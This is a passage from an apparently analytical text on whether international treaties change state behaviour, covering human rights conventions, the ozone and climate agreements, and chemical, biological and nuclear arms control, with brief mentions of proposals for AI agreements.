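In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) found a serious weakness in Fariss's model. It produced the same upward trend when they replaced the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers. When they allowed all the measures to influence the result in a similar way, the improvement disappeared. In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) replied that they had confused changes in how monitors write reports with changes in how scholars score them, and that models that allow for stricter reporting still show improvement.

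The result with random numbers follows from the design of the model. If the standard for torture scores can shift every year, those scores can help to rank countries within a year, but they can't show whether the world is improving. The model has to get that trend from the records of killings. Fariss is probably right that monitors have become stricter, but a decline in massacres is weak evidence of a decline in torture. Even a perfect measure wouldn't solve the problem of selection. His work therefore undermines the claim that the convention made torture worse, but it doesn't establish that the convention reduced torture.

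### What courts and voters can do

Simmons's later book, *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), gives the most developed account of how human rights treaties might work without foreign penalties. She describes three routes. Ratification can put a subject that leaders would otherwise have ignored on the national agenda. Lawyers can use the treaty in domestic courts. Citizens can also organise around a promise their government has made publicly, which gives their demands more legitimacy.

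Whether people bother to do this depends on what they could gain and on their chance of success. The numbers here are invented, but they show the logic:

| Type of state | Value of the possible gain | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable dictatorship | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Partial or new democracy | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Stable democracy | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

A human rights treaty should make the most difference in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Simmons broadly found this, with the clearest reductions in torture after ratification in those countries. People in a stable dictatorship have much to gain from demanding the rights in the treaty, but courts obey the government and protest is dangerous. Such demands usually succeed in a stable democracy, but the law there already protects most of those rights.

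She used instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrument affects how likely a country is to ratify but has no other connection with torture. A constitutional rule that makes any treaty hard to ratify might qualify. If countries with an easier rule ratify more often and also torture less, the treaty is a plausible reason. The method fails if the instrument affects torture in some other way, for example because the same constitution creates stronger courts, and researchers cannot fully rule this out from the data. Her results seem to conflict with Hathaway's finding that ratification helped in full democracies, although the two studies classified countries and measured change differently.

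Court cases can show more directly what a treaty adds. In 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that Spain could seek the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, for torture, but only for acts from late 1988 onwards. By then the Convention against Torture bound all three countries, and Britain had made torture abroad a crime under its own law in order to join. The court excluded most of the alleged crimes because they happened earlier. The convention therefore determined which charges could go ahead, although Britain later released Pinochet because of his health and he died without being convicted.

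In the same year, Israel's Supreme Court banned several methods that the security service used on suspects, including violent shaking. Israel had ratified the convention in 1991, but the court ruled as it did mainly because no Israeli law authorised the methods. It also left open the possibility that an interrogator could plead necessity if prosecuted. The ruling shows that an independent court can restrain a security service in the middle of a conflict, but much of that restraint came from Israeli law.

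Lupu (2013), in *Best Evidence*, argued that domestic courts enforce some rights better than others because even good courts need evidence, which is harder to get for some violations. A newspaper can easily prove that the government has closed it down, but torture happens in secret, and a prisoner may have only his own word against that of his guards. Lupu found that joining the main UN treaty on civil and political rights improved respect for freedom of speech, association and religion, but he did not find a similar improvement for torture and killings. This suggests that requiring states to investigate complaints and admit outside inspectors may matter as much as banning torture.

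Voters are a less reliable safeguard. *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace 2013) found that Americans became less supportive of torture when they learned that it violated international law. But people give up nothing by opposing torture in a survey, and the victims are often suspected criminals or members of an unpopular minority, whose treatment decides few elections. The currency data also suggest that voters are less reliable. Among countries bound by Article VIII, Simmons found that democracy made no clear difference to compliance, whereas moving from a weak to a strong reputation for the rule of law reduced the chance of a breach by 45 percentage points.

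That figure measures compliance, but a country with excellent courts might have left payments unrestricted even without a treaty. Domestic enforcement adds most where the government would otherwise break the rule and judges are independent enough to rule against it. New democracies often meet both conditions, and so do older ones when they fight terrorism or insurgency. A closed dictatorship lacks independent judges, so signing a treaty is unlikely to change its behavior much if other states are unwilling to punish it.

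## Ozone and climate treaties

When a government lets its industries pollute the atmosphere, it harms people abroad, which gives other governments a reason to object. They mostly lack that reason when a government tortures its own citizens. But each country is also tempted to leave the cuts to others, because it benefits from theirs whether or not it makes its own. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addressed this temptation with binding limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, backed by trade bans and funding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but had only a weak penalty, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state choose its own target.

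### Limits, trade bans and money

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They break down the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed that rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 they had strengthened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Under the protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical for every party, if majorities of both rich and developing countries agree. No single government can veto such a change the way the United States blocks decisions at the WTO, although in practice the parties have decided by consensus.

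Two provisions gave reluctant countries a reason to join. The rule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required every party to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties as of 1 January 1990. Parties later stopped exporting these chemicals to non-parties as well. A country outside the protocol could then trade them only with other outsiders, and each new member shrank that market. The ban makes staying out expensive, but it is not enforcement in the strict sense because an outsider has broken no rule.

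The other provision created the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance. It pays the extra cost of complying, for example when a refrigerator factory needs new equipment. As the WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains, an executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects. Roughly, a country gains by joining when

cost of the phase-out − money from the fund < its own benefit from its cuts + trade it would lose outside

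In this invented case, a poor country joins only if the treaty has both the fund and the trade ban. Suppose the phase-out would cost the country $100 million and bring it health benefits of $20 million, while staying out would cost it $30 million in trade. Without the fund, it stays out, because the $100 million cost is more than the $50 million it would gain in health and protected trade. If the fund pays $60 million, the country's own cost falls to $40 million and it joins. Without the trade ban, it would still stay out, because $40 million is more than the $20 million in health benefits.

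The protocol also has a procedure for countries that fall behind. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, any party can send the secretariat a complaint with supporting evidence, and the secretariat has two weeks to forward it to the country concerned. A country can also report itself. A committee of parties then looks for a solution, and the full meeting of parties can offer help, issue a warning or suspend privileges such as the right to trade as a member. Victor (1996) concluded after six years that the procedure had made the protocol significantly more effective.

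Russia was the main early test. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Despite its objections, they tied financial aid to its progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russian factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after foreign governments had helped pay for the closures. As with the oil tankers, the pressure and the money came at the same time, so the case doesn't show which worked.

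Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 percent from its peak. The atmosphere is recovering more slowly. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these chemicals have declined over Antarctica by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole, and projects that the ozone layer there will recover by around 2066.

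### Whether cheap substitutes did the work

Sceptics argue that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it was cheap to comply with. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original limits would cost the United States about $21 billion over many decades and bring trillions of dollars in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. It estimated that the United States would gain more than $1 trillion even if no other country adopted the limits. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling the replacements.

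This is a good reason to think the treaty changed American behaviour less than the fall in CFCs suggests. It is less persuasive for other countries. China and India planned to make far more refrigerators and joined only after the parties agreed to create the fund. The treaty also helped make substitutes cheap. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as the negotiations advanced. A firm has little reason to develop a more expensive refrigerant unless it expects governments to restrict the old one.

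The parties have since used the same system against hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties agreed to cut them in stages. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 developing countries, or about $1.9 million per country.

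The high compliance is weaker evidence than it looks. For most developing countries, the first target was only a freeze from 2024, at a ceiling based on their use in 2020 to 2022 plus a margin for older chemicals they were phasing out. Like a high tariff ceiling, this let them comply without cutting anything. Governments and firms also had a reason to use more HFCs in the years that set the ceiling, which could explain part of the later fall. The steep cuts still to come will be a better test of the amendment.

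### The CFC-11 breach

By 2010 every country had promised to stop making CFC-11, a gas used mainly to blow insulating foam, and the production that governments reported had been close to zero since 2006. The official figures therefore showed almost perfect compliance. But scientists also measure the gas in the air at remote stations, and they can work out how much the world is releasing from

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

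Suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 96,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 42,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions that year must be about 54,000 tonnes.

In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated these emissions:

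| Period | CFC-11 emissions per year |
|---|---|
| Late 1980s (peak) | about 350,000 tonnes |
| 2002 to 2012 | 54,000 tonnes |
| 2014 to 2016 | 67,000 tonnes |

The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Montzka and his co-authors considered explanations that didn't involve new production. Old foam in buildings still leaks CFC-11, but the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years to explain the increase. Shifts in high-altitude winds could account for at most half of it. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall together with pollutants from eastern Asia. Montzka and his co-authors concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

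Other researchers then narrowed down the location. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam factories that admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. In 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The source of the rest remains uncertain, partly because few stations were close enough to detect emissions from other possible sources.

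The Chinese authorities increased inspections and prosecutions. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reports that emissions have returned to the expected level.

Scientists detected the extra emissions, which amounted to about 4 percent of the 1980s peak, without entering a factory or relying on government reports, but it took them more than five years. The emissions figures also understate the breach, because foam traps much of the gas and will leak it for decades. CFC-11 is also unusually easy to monitor, because it has no natural source and spreads through the whole atmosphere. The monitoring system still needs upkeep, and the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track ozone recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery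 advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The emissions fell without other countries imposing trade sanctions on China, so exposure seems to have been enough. But private factories had broken the rule, and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them. Exposure might achieve much less against a government that had itself ordered the breach. The factories' reason for using CFC-11 also weakens the argument about cheap substitutes, since some firms would still make or buy the banned chemical if they could avoid being caught.

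The protocol's limits also leave out CFCs that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, a gap that better detection of breaches would not close. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that some of these CFCs are leaking in larger amounts than expected.

### Kyoto and Canada's exit

Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and most industries, so deep cuts affect far more of the economy than replacing a few chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol set limits only for richer countries. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) describes binding targets for 37 states and the European Union, which together had to cut emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Countries could meet their targets partly by buying credits from others that had cut more. The United States signed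 the protocol but never ratified it, and developing countries such as China had no targets.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target lost the right to sell credits and had 1.3 tonnes deducted from its next allowance for every excess tonne it had emitted. The deduction mattered only if the country accepted another target, and it could negotiate a looser one to cancel out the penalty. The parties never adopted the amendment that the protocol required to make such penalties legally binding.

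Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions to 6 percent below 1990 levels, but by 2010 they were about 17 percent above. In December 2011 its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion, and the government gave notice of withdrawal that month. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended. Because Canada had followed the treaty's exit clause, it never formally missed its target.

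All 36 countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets to the end met them, nine of them only by using credits. But Canada, the clearest failure, had withdrawn, and some targets demanded very little. Russia, for example, only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen by around a third after the Soviet economy collapsed. Downs and colleagues would expect high compliance from a treaty like this.

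Canada, Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set targets for that period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day. Governments have set no further targets under the protocol.

### What Kyoto did to emissions

*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimates that binding targets cut domestic emissions by about 7 percent. To separate the treaty's effect from other differences between countries that accepted targets and those that didn't, it uses membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument, the method Simmons used for human rights treaties. A government that likes international commitments may both join the court and accept a Kyoto target, but joining a criminal court should not directly change how much coal a country burns. The method's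 weakness is that governments which favour international courts may also care more about the climate, and their policies might have reduced emissions without Kyoto.

The 7 percent covers only gases released inside each country. A country's carbon footprint counts the emissions from making everything it consumes, including imports, and Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto had not lowered footprints. If a country closes a steelworks and imports the same steel, its own emissions fall but the world's may not. Kyoto did not count the emissions from making imports against the importing country. In *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods* (Inside Climate News), Bob Ward of the London School of Economics pointed out that ratifying countries were roughly on track by Kyoto's own standards, but nobody held them accountable for emissions they had in effect exported.

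In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) also estimated that Kyoto targets raised the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent, partly because these imports became about 3 percent more carbon-intensive.

These estimates don't quite show that imports cancelled out the domestic cuts. If a country emits 100 million tonnes at home and its imports from countries without targets embody 20 million, the estimates imply that its domestic emissions fall by 7 million tonnes while the carbon in those imports rises by only 1.6 million. The rise would cancel the whole saving only if the imports had embodied almost 90 million tonnes at the start. Other trade changes could explain some of the gap, but the data behind the footprint finding may also have been too noisy to detect a small reduction.

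Felbermayr (2018) concluded that Kyoto affected outcomes despite its lack of enforcement. This seems right for domestic emissions, where the effect is larger than selection alone would produce. The evidence that Kyoto reduced global emissions is much weaker.

### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

Under the Paris Agreement each state sets its own target, in a plan called a nationally determined contribution. The agreement is a binding treaty, but meeting the target is not a binding duty, and some proposals for AI agreements would copy this structure. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice distinguished duties to produce a result from duties to make a serious effort:

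| Conduct | Legal duty under Paris |
|---|---|
| Submit a plan every five years and account for it | Yes, and failing to do so is a breach |
| Make each plan more demanding and as ambitious as possible | Yes, but the state has some discretion |
| Take domestic measures aimed at meeting the target | Yes, the state must make its best efforts |
| Meet the target | No |

The Court held that the plans, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that each state must do its utmost. Several governments had argued before the opinion that the content of a plan was entirely up to them, and the Court rejected that argument.

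This makes the agreement more demanding on paper, but the standard is hard to apply to any one country. Suppose the world needs cuts of 100 units and ten countries each offer 8. Their plans fall short by 20, but that doesn't show which country has broken its duty. The Court held that the standard depends on each state's past emissions, wealth and circumstances, but gave no formula for dividing the burden.

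The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. Parties have a mixed record of meeting even their procedural duties. Only about a dozen of nearly 200 parties submitted their latest plans by the February 2025 deadline, though many did so later. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries also failed to agree on a proposed pact at the annual climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026.

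### The United States and the World Court

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It joined in 2016, withdrew under the first Trump administration and rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, whose administration also promised to cut emissions by 50 to 52 percent, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. President Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later under the exit clause quoted in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*.

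The administration is also leaving the 1992 framework convention that Kyoto and Paris build on. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the American notice of withdrawal to 27 February 2026, so the country remains a party until 27 February 2027. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that the United States sent no official delegation to COP31 in Antalya, although visiting American politicians promised that it would rejoin the Paris Agreement.

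These withdrawals are lawful, and they end the duty to submit plans and pursue domestic measures. But the Court also found that customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, requires even states outside the climate treaties to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate with others. If a state outside the treaties does not cooperate in the way members do, it has to show that its policies still meet the customary duties. A government could breach these duties by failing to regulate private emissions, or by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels.

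The Court added that any injured state can hold each responsible state to account separately. But to obtain compensation, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its own losses. This link is hard to prove when many countries contributed to the same flood or drought.

The opinion is not binding, and the United States no longer accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so an injured country could not simply sue it there. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, and IISD's *UN initiates follow-up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) lists the United States among those opposed. The opinion therefore limits what the United States gains legally by leaving, but it adds no penalty. It is more likely to matter in countries whose judges are willing to use it against their governments.

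### Participation, payments and depth

The Montreal Protocol's most useful pressure was on countries that had not joined. Kyoto's penalty, by contrast, applied only to members, so a country could escape it by leaving. A harsher penalty might only have led Canada to leave sooner. Treaties that penalize missed targets therefore also need to make leaving disadvantageous, or the penalty will mostly affect countries that already intend to stay.

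Trade bans were also easier to use for ozone than they would be for climate. Governments could identify shipments of a few chemicals and block imports of them from countries outside the treaty at little cost to themselves. Almost every product involves some greenhouse gas emissions, so a similar climate ban would disrupt most trade and hurt the countries imposing it.

Payments made it possible to ask more of poor countries without driving them away. The Multilateral Fund could cover a factory's extra costs cheaply because they were limited and fairly easy to calculate. The Paris Agreement also requires rich countries to help finance climate action, but it does not fix an amount. Replacing a country's energy system costs vastly more than replacing its refrigerants, so the same method would need far larger transfers.

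Wide participation does not by itself mean a large effect. Ignoring leakage, a treaty's effect on world emissions is roughly

share of world emissions covered × average cut the treaty causes

If a treaty leads countries with 25 percent of world emissions to cut their own emissions by 7 percent, world emissions fall by 1.75 percent. A treaty that covers 90 percent of world emissions but leads to cuts of only 1 percent reduces world emissions by 0.9 percent. Paris gained almost universal membership by letting states choose their targets, but that did not keep the United States in. The Montreal Protocol achieved both wide membership and deep cuts, but it started with a modest target and tightened it as substitutes improved and the fund brought in poorer countries.

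## Arms control treaties

A secret weapons programme can put a rival at a serious military disadvantage before anyone detects it, whereas a factory that secretly makes a banned refrigerant does slight damage to everyone over decades, which gives other governments time to find it. A government may therefore refuse to disarm, even if it would prefer that nobody had the weapon, because it fears being the only one to comply. Arms control treaties address this fear mainly through verification, which means checking whether the other parties comply, though some treaties allow far more checking than others. Proposals to limit advanced AI often cite these treaties as models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), for example, draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

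### A ban on biological weapons without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. It has 189 parties, and none has ever withdrawn (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged yearly reports about their laboratories, though many never send one. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspections would miss violations while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The objection has some merit, because vaccine research and weapons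 research can use the same organisms and equipment.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three official custodians. At about the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the breach in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits ended within a few years.

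The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for as long as it was a member and faced almost no consequences. The United States complied, but President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so its compliance looks mostly like a selection effect. The convention therefore had little influence on the two largest military powers. It may have discouraged smaller states from starting programmes, but without inspections there is hardly any evidence either way.

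The lack of inspectors also hurts states that comply, because nobody can clear them of false accusations. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of doing so through laboratories in Ukraine. When Russia took its complaint to the Security Council in 2022, only China voted with it. Governments also negotiated the convention long before laboratories could build a virus from a digital sequence, as Berman (2026) notes in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. She argues that the ban already covers such viruses and that the parties should say so.

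### Destroying chemical weapons under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 parties to declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, also visit civilian chemical plants. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention restricts trade with outsiders, which gives states with a chemical industry a reason to join.

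Eight countries declared stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had some 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The other parties tolerated the delay because the work was expensive and inspectors could see it was continuing. The managerial school's explanation fits this case well.

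The Chemical Weapons Convention did not cause all of this destruction. In 1985, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The convention extended that commitment to their whole arsenals and let outsiders verify the destruction. Russia also needed foreign money to build its destruction plants.

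Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed what it declared, but finding what it left out is much harder. Syria is the clearest example. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then worked out a plan under which Syria instead joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by June 2014.

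International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and sarin in 2017. Russia vetoed a renewal of their mandate, but the convention's members voted in 2018 to let the OPCW identify attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The United States punished Syria more severely outside the treaty, with missile strikes in 2017 and again, joined by Britain and France, in 2018. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, its successor invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said it might need to examine more than 100 suspected sites.

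The Chemical Weapons Convention still made a difference in Syria, since the army lost 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it could have used in the war. But Syria joined under threat of attack, so the case is poor evidence that states disarm without enforcement.

Britain says Russia also kept some of its chemical weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. The convention allows any party to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but no government has ever done so.

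### Nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has different rules for two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised to pursue disarmament and to help others with peaceful nuclear technology. The rest promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of them resented the bargain, and the Argentines called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it.

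The superpowers had failed to agree on the much more ambitious Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 and which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapon from spreading. On this account, the treaty required little of the states that designed it, and most of its demands fall on other states.

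The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, inspectors should find 550 kg. If they find 530 kg, the missing 20 kg could be due to measurement error or theft, and they have to investigate. The method depends on the state's declaration being complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had visited. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

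CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards. This record is impressive, but it leaves out states that used their membership to get close to building one.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. They soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States froze its reactors from 1994 until the deal broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, on the grounds that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

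As Finke notes, many other members do not recognise this withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in breach of the treaty. The dispute over the withdrawal has had little practical effect. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested a missile and then a bomb. Later sanctions banned most of its exports, but it has kept its weapons. Inspectors had detected the problem more than a decade before the bomb test, but other states did not find a response that worked.

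### Iran after the attacks

Iran is still a member of the NPT. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, it accepted tight limits on its uranium enrichment, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States then struck Iranian nuclear sites. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

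By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged, according to the head of the IAEA (2025). A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in September that inspectors had not visited any declared nuclear facility since June. Iran had not told inspectors the exact location of its fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

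The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer determine the amount, condition or location of this uranium.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) calls this the first such report in 20 years and links it to a long investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. The report will probably not lead to new sanctions, because China and Russia can veto them. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic. The Security Council's earlier sanctions had returned in September 2025, under a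 provision of the 2015 nuclear deal that no permanent member could veto.

Iran denies any breach. Its foreign ministry blames the American and Israeli attacks for the loss of access, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The denial is weak, since the uranium traces and the board's finding both predate the first attack. But Iran is right that inspectors had far better access before the bombing than after it. The attacks harmed Iran much more than any penalty the treaty provides for, and they also gave it a reason to shut out the inspectors who could tell whether it was building a bomb.

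Iran may now leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its parliament was debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said that withdrawal bills were formally registered and that members were willing to pass them, as Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil*.

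### Whether the treaty reduced weapons programmes

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may partly explain this, but so may American alliances, the expense of a weapons programme and the fact that most governments never wanted the weapons.

Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a count of 13 studies, of which six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Comparisons between members and non-members are hard to interpret because countries that want nuclear weapons may be less likely to join. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want the bomb and that the treaty changes no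 country's behavior. If eight of the ten stay out, along with 12 countries that don't want it, 40 percent of non-members will pursue the bomb but only 2.5 percent of members will.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Like Simmons and Hopkins in their study of the IMF's currency rules, they matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. In the matched data, the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. If the matching removed the effect of selection, membership cut the risk by more than four-fifths.

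CSIS regards this as the most credible estimate so far but doubts that any statistical method can settle the question. It argues that three kinds of government look the same in the data. Some join because they never wanted the bomb. Others want it but join under pressure, then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions make a programme too risky. In the third group, leaders who want the bomb inherit the treaty from predecessors who did not, and leaving would reveal their plans. The treaty constrains the second and third groups but not the first. Every government has a strong incentive to claim that it belongs to the first group, so researchers cannot easily measure what it wants.

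Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this weakness, and calculate that an unmeasured cause would have to be very strong to reverse their result. The bias could also make the treaty look less effective than it is, because some governments that want the bomb join under pressure. Matching also cannot correct for the treaty's effect on countries that have not joined. If Brazil feels safer because Argentina has given up its nuclear ambitions, the treaty affects Brazil even if Brazil is not a member, and a comparison of members with outsiders will miss part of that effect.

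Individual cases suggest that the NPT had some effect, usually in combination with American pressure. South Korea was working towards a bomb in the 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975 under pressure from the United States. Taiwan was under safeguards when inspectors and American intelligence noticed suspicious work, and the United States forced it to stop. Iraq and Libya joined the treaty and pursued weapons anyway. The NPT probably did reduce the number of weapons programmes, though by less than the raw figures imply, and part of the reduction came from a powerful ally ready to act on what inspectors found.

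### Counting warheads under New START

The United States and Russia each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other, so each could answer a breach by building more of its own. New START, in force from February 2011, set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, with each bomber counting as one
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not

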